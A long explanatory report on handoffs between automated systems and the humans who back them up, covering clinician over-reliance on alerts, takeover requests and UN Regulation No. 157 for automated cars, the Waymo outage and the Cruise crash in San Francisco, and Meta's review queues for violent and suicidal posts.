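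Clinicians tend to ask for explanations. In a survey reported in *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention* (Brown, Benhamou and colleagues, 2020), 94% preferred to know which features had led the software to flag a patient for suicide risk. But explanations don't reliably stop clinicians from deferring to the software. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect.

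In Chanda's study, when doctors thought that a citation supported the model's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they kept it in 23 of 25. This fits the idea that a plausible reason makes a wrong answer harder to resist, but it doesn't prove that the citations misled them, since a doctor who already doubted their own answer may have read the citation more generously. For a crisis flag, it might be safer to show the reviewer the earlier messages than a paragraph on why the software raised it.

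Displaying the software's uncertainty is another common proposal, which Dratsch made after the mammography experiment, but there is little evidence that it helps. The suspicion scores in Taib's study may have helped readers dismiss false marks, but the software gave no score for the cancers it missed. In the Colorado trial, the screen showed the probability that a child would enter foster care within two years, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score. A score of "15 out of 20" sounds alarming if nobody mentions the 14%, so a service that wants reviewers to think about probabilities may have to leave the score out.

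A service could also test its reviewers by slipping invented messages into the queue, some harmless but flagged, others dangerous but unflagged, and counting how many each reviewer gets right. Fifty cases of one kind would measure a reviewer's detection rate to within about 14 percentage points, enough to notice a drop like the one in Taib's study. None of the experiments described here tested whether planted cases make reviewers more careful. They might, since people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it repeat a mistake, but too many planted errors could teach reviewers to ignore correct flags. The service would also have to make sure no invented case reached the police.

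Rotation, in which reviewers spend part of their time working without the software, might keep their own skills in use. The evidence for this is indirect. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who looked for precancerous growths during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 22.4% of unassisted examinations, down from 28.4% before. Seasonal differences or a change in patients could explain part of the fall, and the study didn't test whether regular unassisted work would have prevented it.

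### Short time limits

Most of these remedies take time, and so does any independent check. Reviewers can accept or dismiss a flag in a few seconds, but reading the earlier conversation for evidence against it may take minutes, and they can skip that reading when they have to hurry. If volume doubled in the example service, its 13 reviewers would have to cut each review from five minutes to 2.7 to keep up.

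De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased over-reliance on software. The experiments on mammograms and language models didn't compare different time limits, so they can't show how large the effect would be for crisis flags. The direction of the effect may also depend on how accurate earlier flags were, with hurried reviewers approving the next flag if they are used to accurate ones and dismissing it if they are used to false ones.

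The Cerebral study also used the specialists' quick decisions to judge the software's accuracy. If the specialists sometimes agreed with a flag because the software had raised it, the true share of correct flags was lower than the reported 66%. The company could check this by giving a second specialist a mixture of flagged and unflagged messages, with plenty of time and no indication of which were flagged.

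## Takeover requests and safe stops in automated cars

Some cars can drive themselves on certain roads but need a person to take over when the software reaches its limits. Engineers call this conditional automation, or level 3 on the scale set by the standards body SAE International. In a level 2 car, the software steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. In a level 3 car, the driver may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. A level 4 car has to reach safety by itself even if nobody responds.

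A takeover request goes straight to the responder, who is already in the driver's seat, because no reviewer could check it in time. The car normally keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. Its designers have to decide how many seconds to give the driver and what the car should do if the driver takes longer.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with a total of 4,556 participants. Take-over time ran from the takeover request, or from the appearance of a hazard on the road if the car gave no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The 520 average times from these experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

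Much of that range reflects how much time the drivers had. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. In urgent situations the mean was 2.25 seconds, compared with 3.95 seconds in situations with little urgency. Zhang and colleagues also looked at experiments that changed one condition and kept the others the same:

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
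| More time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver holds a device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Driver looks at something else, hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Driver's eyes are closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal only | 1.41 seconds faster |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of signal each come from five or fewer studies. Holding a device probably matters so much because the driver has to put it down and move both arms, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request.

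Extra warning time is mostly beneficial, even though drivers take over more slowly when they have it. Earlier meta-analyses cited in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) found that each additional second of warning makes drivers 0.2 to 0.3 seconds slower. If a car warns five seconds earlier, the driver uses 1 to 1.5 of those seconds and has at least 3.5 more to spare. Drivers with time to spare check the mirrors and sit up properly before they take the wheel. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against treating a low average takeover time as a goal in itself, and recommend longer-range sensors.

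An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing was wrong, while they were either monitoring the system or reading a newspaper. Takeovers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h), according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). The car would have covered about 60 metres before the fastest takeover and 800 metres before the slowest. Drivers took longer when they were reading, and their times varied more.

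In the 25 older studies that Eriksson and Stanton reviewed, the mean reaction time was 2.96 seconds. Those studies mostly tested emergencies, so the times show how fast drivers can react under pressure. There is no reason to put drivers under the same pressure when a car is about to leave the motorway as planned.

Some drivers may take even longer than 25.7 seconds. The requests in the simulator came every 30 to 45 seconds, so nobody had time to become absorbed in the newspaper. Someone who has been reading for an hour could well be slower. The meta-analysis has a similar weakness, because most of its experiments asked the same person to take over several times, and practice makes people faster. It also leaves out drivers who never reacted. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, which could bias the results toward slower times, since a driver in a simulator has less reason to hurry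 than one who could actually crash.

### What the driver has to do after taking the wheel

Takeover time ends when the driver first moves the wheel or a pedal. At that moment the driver may still not know which lane is free, how fast the car ahead is braking, or why the request came. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* uses the term stabilisation for the next phase, in which the driver resolves the situation and gets used to driving again. It describes an experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake but did nothing else to prevent a collision.

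A fast takeover can be unsafe. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. Eriksson warned that the seven-second lead time used in some studies of emergencies could cause sudden swerves and lane changes during routine handovers. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), which deals with takeovers on real roads, also notes that takeover time alone doesn't show whether a takeover was safe. Researchers also measure how hard the driver steers and brakes, how much room the car leaves around an obstacle, and the time to collision (the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is approaching it).

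A hand on the wheel, like a nurse's tap on "acknowledge", shows that somebody has received the alert, but the handoff gap ends only when that person understands the situation well enough to deal with it. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, takeover time is only the minimum that a sufficient warning has to cover. *Post-Takeover Proficiency* cites two studies in which researchers found stabilisation almost impossible in certain situations and recommended that the car stop automatically without asking the driver.

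Real cars can fall far short of that minimum. In road tests published in 2025, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* examined what two cars did when they reached the limits of their automated steering. One car issued its takeover request an average of 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Both times are shorter than the fastest average in the meta-analysis. A driver who is already watching the road may notice the drift without needing the alert. But automation bias can affect drivers too, and anyone who assumes the car is safe because it hasn't issued an alert would react too late.

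### What UN Regulation No. 157 requires

International rules set the length of the warning for one kind of level 3 car, those with automated lane keeping systems. These systems drive the car on motorway-type roads for long periods without driver input, according to *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, sets the conditions for approving them. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, which in practice restricted them to traffic jams. The amended version, UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect in January 2023. It raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022).

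The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, for example because the motorway ends, it must ask early enough that it can stop before that point without the driver's help. If something unexpected happens, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. The request combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both. The car must also switch off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else, a rule that UNECE describes as a way to prevent misunderstanding or misuse. The rule doesn't deal with a phone or newspaper in the driver's hands, which is probably a worse distraction than a film on the dashboard.

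Within four seconds of starting, the warning has to become more intense and include something the driver can feel, such as vibration. The warning continues until the driver takes over or the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre. The car keeps driving in the meantime, although it may slow down. If a collision is imminent, the car has to brake or swerve by itself.

If a driver responds to the request only by taking hold of the wheel, the regulation also requires the system to confirm that the driver is attentive before it switches off, for instance from the direction of their gaze. This check is sensible, but a camera can't detect whether a driver who is looking at the traffic has understood it.

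If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts the minimal risk manoeuvre, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. If there is a severe fault, the car can start the manoeuvre immediately. It turns on its hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared (m/s²), which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. In the simplest version, the car stops in its lane. Under the amended rules, a suitably equipped car can change lanes first to reach a safer place.

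Ten seconds is a long way at motorway speed. The table assumes that the car keeps its speed throughout the warning and then brakes at 4 m/s², so that the braking distance is the speed squared divided by 8:

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Speed in metres per second | 16.7 | 36.1 |
| Distance during the ten-second warning | 167 m | 361 m |
| Braking distance | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total distance | 201 m | 524 m |
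| Time from request to standstill | 14 seconds | 19 seconds |

The driver can't count on having ten seconds before the car reaches an obstacle. If the sensors detect a stopped lorry 200 metres away, a car at 130 km/h gets there in 5.5 seconds, so the car has to avoid the lorry by itself. The full ten seconds are useful mainly when the road ahead is clear and the system has some other reason to stop driving, such as fading lane markings or the end of the motorway. A car with conditional automation must therefore be able to handle emergencies alone, at least for a while.

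The average takeover time in the meta-analysis is well below the ten-second limit, but the slowest driver at Southampton would have far exceeded it. A car travelling at 113 km/h that followed the regulation would have stopped about 18 seconds after the request, nearly 8 seconds before that driver took over. However, the driver wasn't in any danger, and a warning that grows more intense would probably have produced a faster response.

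A sleeping driver would need more time. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study of people who had just woken up, used a 30-second request. The car raised the reclined seat, a voice asked the driver to take over, and a tone sounded every five seconds, then continuously for the last five. After that the car stopped. A car moving at 130 km/h would travel more than a kilometre in that time, so a longer limit requires it to handle even more on its own.

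Some drivers will miss a takeover request however long they are given to respond. If 100,000 cars each made one request a day and drivers missed one in a thousand, there would be 100 minimal risk manoeuvres every day. Some of those cars would stop in a live motorway lane with fast traffic behind them, which is a good reason to let them change lanes before stopping.

### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power outage

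A robotaxi has no driver, but when its software has low confidence about what to do, it can contact a remote employee, who sees the scene through the car's cameras and may be in another state. The car can often stand still while it waits, so a delay of half a minute may do no harm. On 20 December 2025, many robotaxis in San Francisco needed remote help at the same time.

A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs a large robotaxi service there, programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may first ask remote staff for a "confirmation check" that it is making the safest choice. The company had introduced these checks as a precaution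 when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time requests spiked, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers.

Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars put on their hazard lights and stopped before the intersection, while others stopped in the middle of it and forced traffic to swerve around them. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

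*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a public hearing in March 2026, reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled in the outage. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the outage.

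Waymo emphasises that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This is less impressive next to the authority's figure, which amounts to roughly one stalled car for every five successful crossings. The comparison is rough because some cars stalled in traffic rather than at a signal, perhaps behind another robotaxi.

Requests for help normally come from separate cars with separate problems, and a small staff can deal with them one by one. The outage gave cars across the city the same problem within a short time, and each car that waited made the traffic worse for the others. A scholar writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately. An employee who answers requests in order of arrival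 might give a car permission to enter a crossing that it can't reach because the car in front is still waiting for an answer.

The overload also slowed the hotline that police and firefighters use to reach Waymo, so even people who could see that a car was in the way had to wait for the company. City officials told the hearing that Waymo's responses to the emergency services and other city staff were unacceptably slow, and took almost an hour in one case.

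Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also told the hearing that it had adjusted the driving software, given its hotline dispatchers more training and created a way to triage operational problems.

The first of these changes amounts to raising the escalation threshold, because a car with information about the outage requests human help only at a higher level of uncertainty. This is probably the most effective remedy, as it reduces the number of requests when staff are busiest. However, nobody will catch some of the mistakes that a confirmation check would have caught. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often employees used to overrule the cars, and Waymo hasn't given a figure. Triage can get the car in front of a fire engine moved sooner, but it doesn't give staff more time.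 Waymo declined to tell the city how many cars there are for each remote operator or when it would increase its capacity, so outsiders can't calculate how long the queue would be next time.

Waymo could also change what a car does while it waits. For example, a car that gets no answer within a minute could look for a place to park instead of blocking an intersection. It would have to start before the traffic around it stops moving.

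### The Cruise collision

Pulling over automatically can be dangerous too. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi, which had no passengers, hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over.

The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and later released. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its data with the findings of a second investigation, by a law firm. These are the main events, in seconds from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian:

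| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to steer and brake |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 30 km/h, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see that the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
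| 8.8 | The car comes to rest after about 6 metres |

Cruise's software had two main responses to a collision. It could keep the car where it was or pull over to get out of traffic. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the choice depended on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the collision seemed.

The software worked out the point of impact from the last position its sensors had recorded for the other road user. But the pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser light) could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and treated the frontal collision as a side impact, which called for a milder response. As a result, the car pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop.

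A second mistake made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to take it, but it failed to detect this because its map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane. With a correct map, it might have stayed where it was despite the first mistake.

The car's software did not detect that the car was dragging a woman, even though a side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The car stopped because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software interpreted as a technical problem. Otherwise, according to Koopman, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

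Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, and that a human driver probably couldn't have either. Koopman points out that, according to figures in Exponent's own report, the car could have stopped in time if it had braked the instant the pedestrian landed in its lane. There is no real dispute about the pull-over, since Exponent itself writes that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without finding out what had happened.

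Remote staff could have done the same for the robotaxi, since they were connected within five seconds. But the car paused for only a twentieth of a second, so they had no chance to intervene. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers wanted to get cars out of the way quickly because stranded robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism. That criticism had some merit, as the waiting cars in the power outage show. After a collision, however, it is better to block a lane for a few seconds so that a person can look at the video.

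If dragging a person is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes, the car should pull over only when the probability that nobody is underneath is above 99.9%. Cruise's software had lost track of a pedestrian moments earlier, and the car had just hit something the software couldn't identify, so it had no basis for that much confidence. Koopman recommends that no car move after a collision until it has established where everyone nearby is, including anyone who might be under it.

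The name "minimal risk manoeuvre" makes this problem easy to miss. Koopman points out that the engineering standard behind the term only requires a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk doesn't have to be the lowest possible, and meeting the definition doesn't guarantee safety. Pulling over usually lowers the risk of being hit from behind, but in this case the danger was under the car.

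The remote staff didn't complete the handoff to the emergency services either. They knew that the car had hit a pedestrian, but Koopman found no indication that anyone working for Cruise called 911. A bystander called after about two minutes, and the first emergency crew arrived after eight. The crew then used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep the car still. Cruise's incident team, relying on information from the remote centre, initially classed the event as a minor collision.

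Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and changed the collision response. The company reported that, with the new version, the car would have stayed where it was that night.

### What engineers can test in advance

Automated cars have an advantage over the systems in hospitals and crisis services because they can usually reach a physically safe state without anyone's help. A car parked at the side of the road is seldom a danger to anybody, whereas sepsis continues while an alert goes unanswered, and a suicidal person is no safer because the software has stopped. The exceptions for cars are serious but fairly easy to list. They include a car stopped in a fast lane, one blocking an intersection that an ambulance needs to cross, and one with a person under its wheels.

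Researchers can also test how long the handoff should be allowed to take by giving drivers in a simulator 7, 10 or 30 seconds and counting the crashes, without anyone getting hurt. A crisis line can't make suicidal callers wait for randomly chosen periods to see how long is too long. A car's designer can then compare the drivers' times with distances calculated from speed and braking, and a regulator can check on a test track whether the car warns and stops as it should.

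Such tests work best for situations that somebody has thought of. Cruise estimated that its software fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of the accident. At the estimated rate, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so ordinary driving would probably not have revealed the fault. Cruise worked out how often the fault might recur by searching its driving data and running simulations, but only after its engineers had learned from the collision what to look for.

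An overloaded remote centre is easier to anticipate. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Koopman as saying that regulators should now demand some proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. A company could provide part of that proof by running a drill in which the whole fleet sends simulated requests at once, and measuring how long the last car waits for an answer.

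## Content moderation: what happens to a post while it waits for review

A post on a social network keeps reaching new viewers while it waits for review, and some of them may copy it, whereas a robotaxi that needs a remote employee's help can often stand still until someone answers. The moderator who reviews the post can end most of that danger by removing it. But if the post suggests that its author may attempt suicide, the moderator has to find someone who can reach that person.

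### How the queue is ordered

*How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020) describes two routes for a suspicious post on Facebook. If the software rates a violation of the rules as nearly certain, it may remove the post at once. If a violation is less certain, it sends the post to a queue for human review. The order of the queue depends on how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta listed the same three factors in November 2024.

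Meta doesn't publish a formula. Multiplying the three factors would be a poor choice, because a suicidal post would then get a low rank if few people saw it, although the danger to its author doesn't depend on the audience. A better formula would count offline harm separately:

*priority = probability of violation × (offline harm + harm per view × expected views)*

With invented numbers, three posts might compare like this:

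| Post | Probability | Offline harm | Harm per view | Views expected in the next hour | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicide threat | 20% | 10,000 | 0 | 30 | 2,000 |
| Hateful video that is spreading fast | 60% | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| Insult aimed at a local figure | 90% | 0 | 1 | 100 | 90 |

Meta's actual ranking probably works similarly, since Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes prioritizing both posts about terrorism and suicide and viral posts that break the rules.

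The insult is the most likely of the three to break the rules, but it may never reach a reviewer if more serious posts keep arriving. King and Gotimer acknowledged that their teams would be less likely to review reports of minor violations that few people see. Software can also close a user's report without human involvement.

Meta sends each post to reviewers with the right language and expertise. This is necessary, but it splits one large queue into many small ones. Suppose the 16 reviewers in the earlier example, who kept the mean wait to 16 seconds, worked in four language teams of four. Even if the flags were divided evenly, the mean wait would rise to about 2.6 minutes, because idle reviewers in one language can't help with a backlog in another.

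### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019, an attacker killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. Facebook, as Meta was then called, described its response in Sonderby (2019), in *Update on New Zealand*, and at greater length in Rosen, in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. In this timeline, the minutes run from the start of the broadcast:

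| Time | Event, according to Facebook |
|---|---|
| Minute 0 | The broadcast starts |
| Minutes 0 to 17 | It gets fewer than 200 views and no user reports |
| Minute 17 | The broadcast ends, but the recording stays up |
| Minute 29 | The first user reports the video |
| Time not published | New Zealand police contact Facebook, which removes the video within minutes, after about 4,000 views in total |
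| First 24 hours | Facebook removes about 1.5 million copies |

Business Insider reports that Jared Holt, a journalist at Right Wing Watch, said he had reported the stream during the attack. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), Facebook said on the first day that police had alerted it "shortly after the livestream commenced", but neither later account gives a time for the call, so it is unclear how long the original stayed up.

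Facebook sped up its review of any video that a user reported while it was live. It did the same for videos that had ended in the past few hours, but only if the user gave suicide as the reason. The user who made the first report in Facebook's timeline, at minute 29, chose another reason, so the report went through a slower procedure.

Rosen attributes the software's failure to a lack of examples. A detector needs thousands of similar videos to learn from, and few such attacks had been broadcast. He also feared that a more sensitive detector would flag thousands of video game streams and bury the real emergencies. Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever* describes an internal document from June 2019, which a whistleblower later released. According to the document, the video scored fairly low on Facebook's measure of graphic violence, and the software could detect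 violations only after five minutes of broadcast. The low score was probably the bigger problem, since 12 minutes of the broadcast remained after the first five.

By the time Facebook removed the original, the copies had become the main problem. Before Facebook knew about the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook made a digital fingerprint of the original so that its software could recognise copies, but people filmed their screens, recorded television broadcasts and edited the video, some of them to avoid detection. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions. It blocked over 1.2 million copies at upload, about four in five of those it removed, and took down another 300,000 after they appeared. It also began matching soundtracks, which can identify a copy whose picture has changed too much to match. A year later,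 Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2020) found eight versions still on Facebook.

Facebook then trained its detector on police and military footage and on simulations, which cut the time to flag such a video from five minutes to about 12 seconds, according to the leaked document. It also let users report violence or terrorism with one click. Rosen (2019) announced in *Protecting Facebook Live From Abuse and Investing in Manipulated Media Research* that people who broke the most serious rules would lose access to live video after one offence, for example for 30 days. The 12-second figure doesn't show how often the new detector missed an attack or raised a false alarm. Gizmodo lists two later killings that the software failed to flag, and an extremist's threat of violence that stayed live for hours.

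Facebook rejected a broadcast delay like the one some television stations use. Rosen argued that nobody could watch millions of streams a day before they went out, and that a delay would also slow users' reports and the arrival of help. This was a strong argument while detection took five minutes. With a 15-second delay, software that needs only 12 seconds could stop a stream before anyone saw the violence, but only if it recognised the attack. Viewers who might have helped someone in danger would still see the stream 15 seconds late.

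### Posts that suggest a suicide risk

Facebook first used a list of keywords to detect suicidal posts, but people often use the same words to exaggerate, for instance about homework. According to a Facebook engineering article (2018), three programs replaced the list. One gave weights to words and phrases in the post, and another did the same for the comments below it. The third combined the two scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week. Posts that scored above a threshold went to specially trained reviewers. The engineers later added neural networks, including one trained on comments below posts that reviewers had escalated for possible help in person.

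The comments were informative because friends react differently to different levels of danger. "Tell me where you are" suggested a more urgent case than "Call anytime". But the software can't use this signal until somebody comments, which delays detection, and a person whose friends don't respond may be harder to detect.

If a reviewer thinks the person who posted is at risk, Facebook shows that person helpline numbers and suggests contacting a friend. In the 2018 system, this happened the next time the person opened Facebook. If the danger seems imminent, the company may also contact local emergency services, which carry out a "wellness check".

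*Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) reported that automated detection had led to over 100 such checks in one month. A second article from Facebook (2018), published that September, put the total above 1,000. Two months later, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, quoted by TheBlaze, wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. This figure may include people whose friends had reported them. None of the totals shows how many of these people were in danger, or what happened to them afterwards.

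Rosen also wrote that reports the software marked as urgent reached the authorities twice as quickly as others. He gave no times, so the saving could be minutes or hours. The software may not account for all of it, because reviewers may decide faster about the most obvious emergencies anyway. Police response times also leave out the wait before an alert arrives. Rediff's *UP Police-Meta Coordination Saves Life After Instagram Suicide Alert* (2026) reports that Meta's alert about the man in Meerut arrived at 6:53 pm and that officers reached him within eight minutes. It doesn't report when he posted his video, so these times don't show how long detection and review took.

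The system drew early criticism. In MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), the legal scholar Mason Marks called for transparent testing and warned that people who fear a police visit might stop talking openly about suicide. Antigone Davis, Facebook's head of safety, replied that too much detail could let people "play games with the system". That concern might justify keeping the exact signals secret, though the engineers had already published several of them. Facebook could still publish the share of alerts that turn out to be false, because that figure wouldn't help anyone evade or trigger the detector.

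Privacy is a separate problem, because the software infers something about a person's mental health from posts written for other purposes. Halsband (2022) weighs the possible benefit against privacy and autonomy, and proposes that companies work with public institutions. This could let health researchers find out whether the checks help, but it would also give more people access to sensitive data.

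The system, including human review, still runs on Facebook and Instagram. According to Rosen, the 2017 expansion beyond the United States left out the European Union. Meta still says only that it can use the technology to get people help "in many countries". It also tries not to recommend posts about people's own experiences of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which limits the posts' spread without removing them.

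### Ways to treat a post in the meantime

A platform can leave a post up, limit its spread, put a warning screen in front of it, hide it temporarily, or remove it and let the author appeal. Suppose a post gets 1,000 views an hour, a reviewer will reach it in three hours, and there is a 40% chance that it breaks the rules. If the platform leaves it up, the expected number of harmful views is 40% of 3,000, or 1,200. If the platform hides it, the expected number of harmless views lost is 60% of 3,000, or 1,800. The other options fall in between:

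| Measure during the three hours | Expected harmful views | Expected harmless views lost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | 1,200 | 0 |
| Warning screen that half of viewers click past | 600 | 900 |
| Cut its reach by four-fifths | 240 | 1,440 |
| Temporary hold | 0 | 1,800 |
| Removal with appeal | 0 | 1,800, and all later ones unless an appeal succeeds |

Leaving the post up is the best choice here if a harmful view does as much damage as a lost harmless view, but hiding it is better if a harmful view does twice as much. A platform therefore needs to judge how harmful each type of post is before it chooses a measure.

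The number of views isn't always enough to decide what to do with a post while it waits for review. A warning screen suits a graphic video that some people have good reason to watch. *Facebook’s Content Screening Guidelines Leaked* (Morris, 2017) reports that moderators marked many videos of violent deaths as disturbing but left them up because of their value for public awareness. But a screen does little to protect someone whose private photographs are in the post, because the people who click past it are probably the ones the victim most wants to keep out.

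Meta leaves a suicidal person's livestream running at first because viewers may be able to help. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Using Artificial Intelligence To Help Prevent Suicide*, the company seemed willing to risk broadcasting a suicide so that viewers could have that chance.

A temporary hold also needs a fallback in case no one reviews the post. If the post reappears after a day, a dangerous post can return because the staff were busy. If it stays hidden, it has in effect been removed without anyone deciding to remove it. It would make sense to set the fallback by severity, so that a suspected terrorist video stays hidden and a possible insult comes back. The platform should notify the author in either case, because people can't appeal a restriction they don't know about.

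### Delay and error in 2025 and 2026

Meta publishes more about wrong removals than about posts waiting for review. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put wrong removals at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content posted on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. On 200 billion pieces, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes. Because the percentage is a share of all content posted, it doesn't show how likely a removal is to be wrong. If Meta removed one billion pieces, 200 million mistakes would mean that one removal in five was wrong. Meta added that a bug had briefly more than doubled wrong removals at the end of 2025.

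The figure also leaves out harmful posts that stay up. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a fabricated video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland appeared to excuse sexual violence by refugees. The councillor and another user reported it, but Meta's software didn't give it enough priority for human review. Both appealed, and still nobody at Meta looked at it. One of them then went to the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review its decisions. The board ordered the video's removal in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, published ten months after the post. By then, the video and the album containing it had received more than 5,000 views.

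A shorter queue might not have changed the outcome. Meta's staff examined the video when the board raised the case, and concluded that it broke no rules and didn't need an AI label. A majority of the board considered the video hate speech against refugees, but thought that if it hadn't been, it should have stayed up with a "High Risk AI" label. A minority saw it as political speech about a politician's supposed views. According to *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'* (Bell, 2026), the board asked Meta to prioritise user-reported AI content. That would bring such cases to a reviewer sooner, but reviewers would still need clearer rules.

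Meta is shifting more of its content review to AI. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports a plan to automate over 90% of review for some formats by the end of 2026. Employees told the Guardian that some remaining teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and that the AI handles nuance poorly, especially in languages other than English. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) also includes Meta's reply that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

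Both accounts may be accurate, because an average over all posts can improve while decisions in less common languages get worse. Automation removes the wait for posts the AI can decide alone. Difficult posts still need human review, and they will wait longer if Meta cuts its staff faster than the AI reduces their work. EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale* says that people will continue to decide on account appeals and reports to law enforcement. Those reports presumably include most suicide alerts, so how quickly those alerts are handled depends on how many trained reviewers Meta keeps.

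### The EU's one-hour rule

For most illegal content, the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle users' notices in a timely manner but sets no fixed deadline. Under Regulation (EU) 2021/784, which has applied since June 2022, a company must remove terrorist content, or block access to it throughout the EU, within one hour of receiving a removal order from a national authority.

The hour for removing the post starts when the order arrives, regardless of how long the post has been online or how many users have reported it. If the order contains an obvious error or lacks necessary information, the company can ask for clarification, and the hour starts when the answer arrives. If a technical failure or another obstacle outside its control makes removal impossible, the hour starts once the obstacle is gone. Except in an emergency, the authority must explain the procedure to a company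 at least 12 hours before sending that company its first order.

The main argument for the one-hour rule is that violent videos can spread widely in their first hours, and a company that treats an official order like any other report might leave it in the queue. A fixed limit forces the company to have somebody available at night. An hour is also more feasible for an official order than for a user's report, because the authority has already found the content and judged it to be terrorist.

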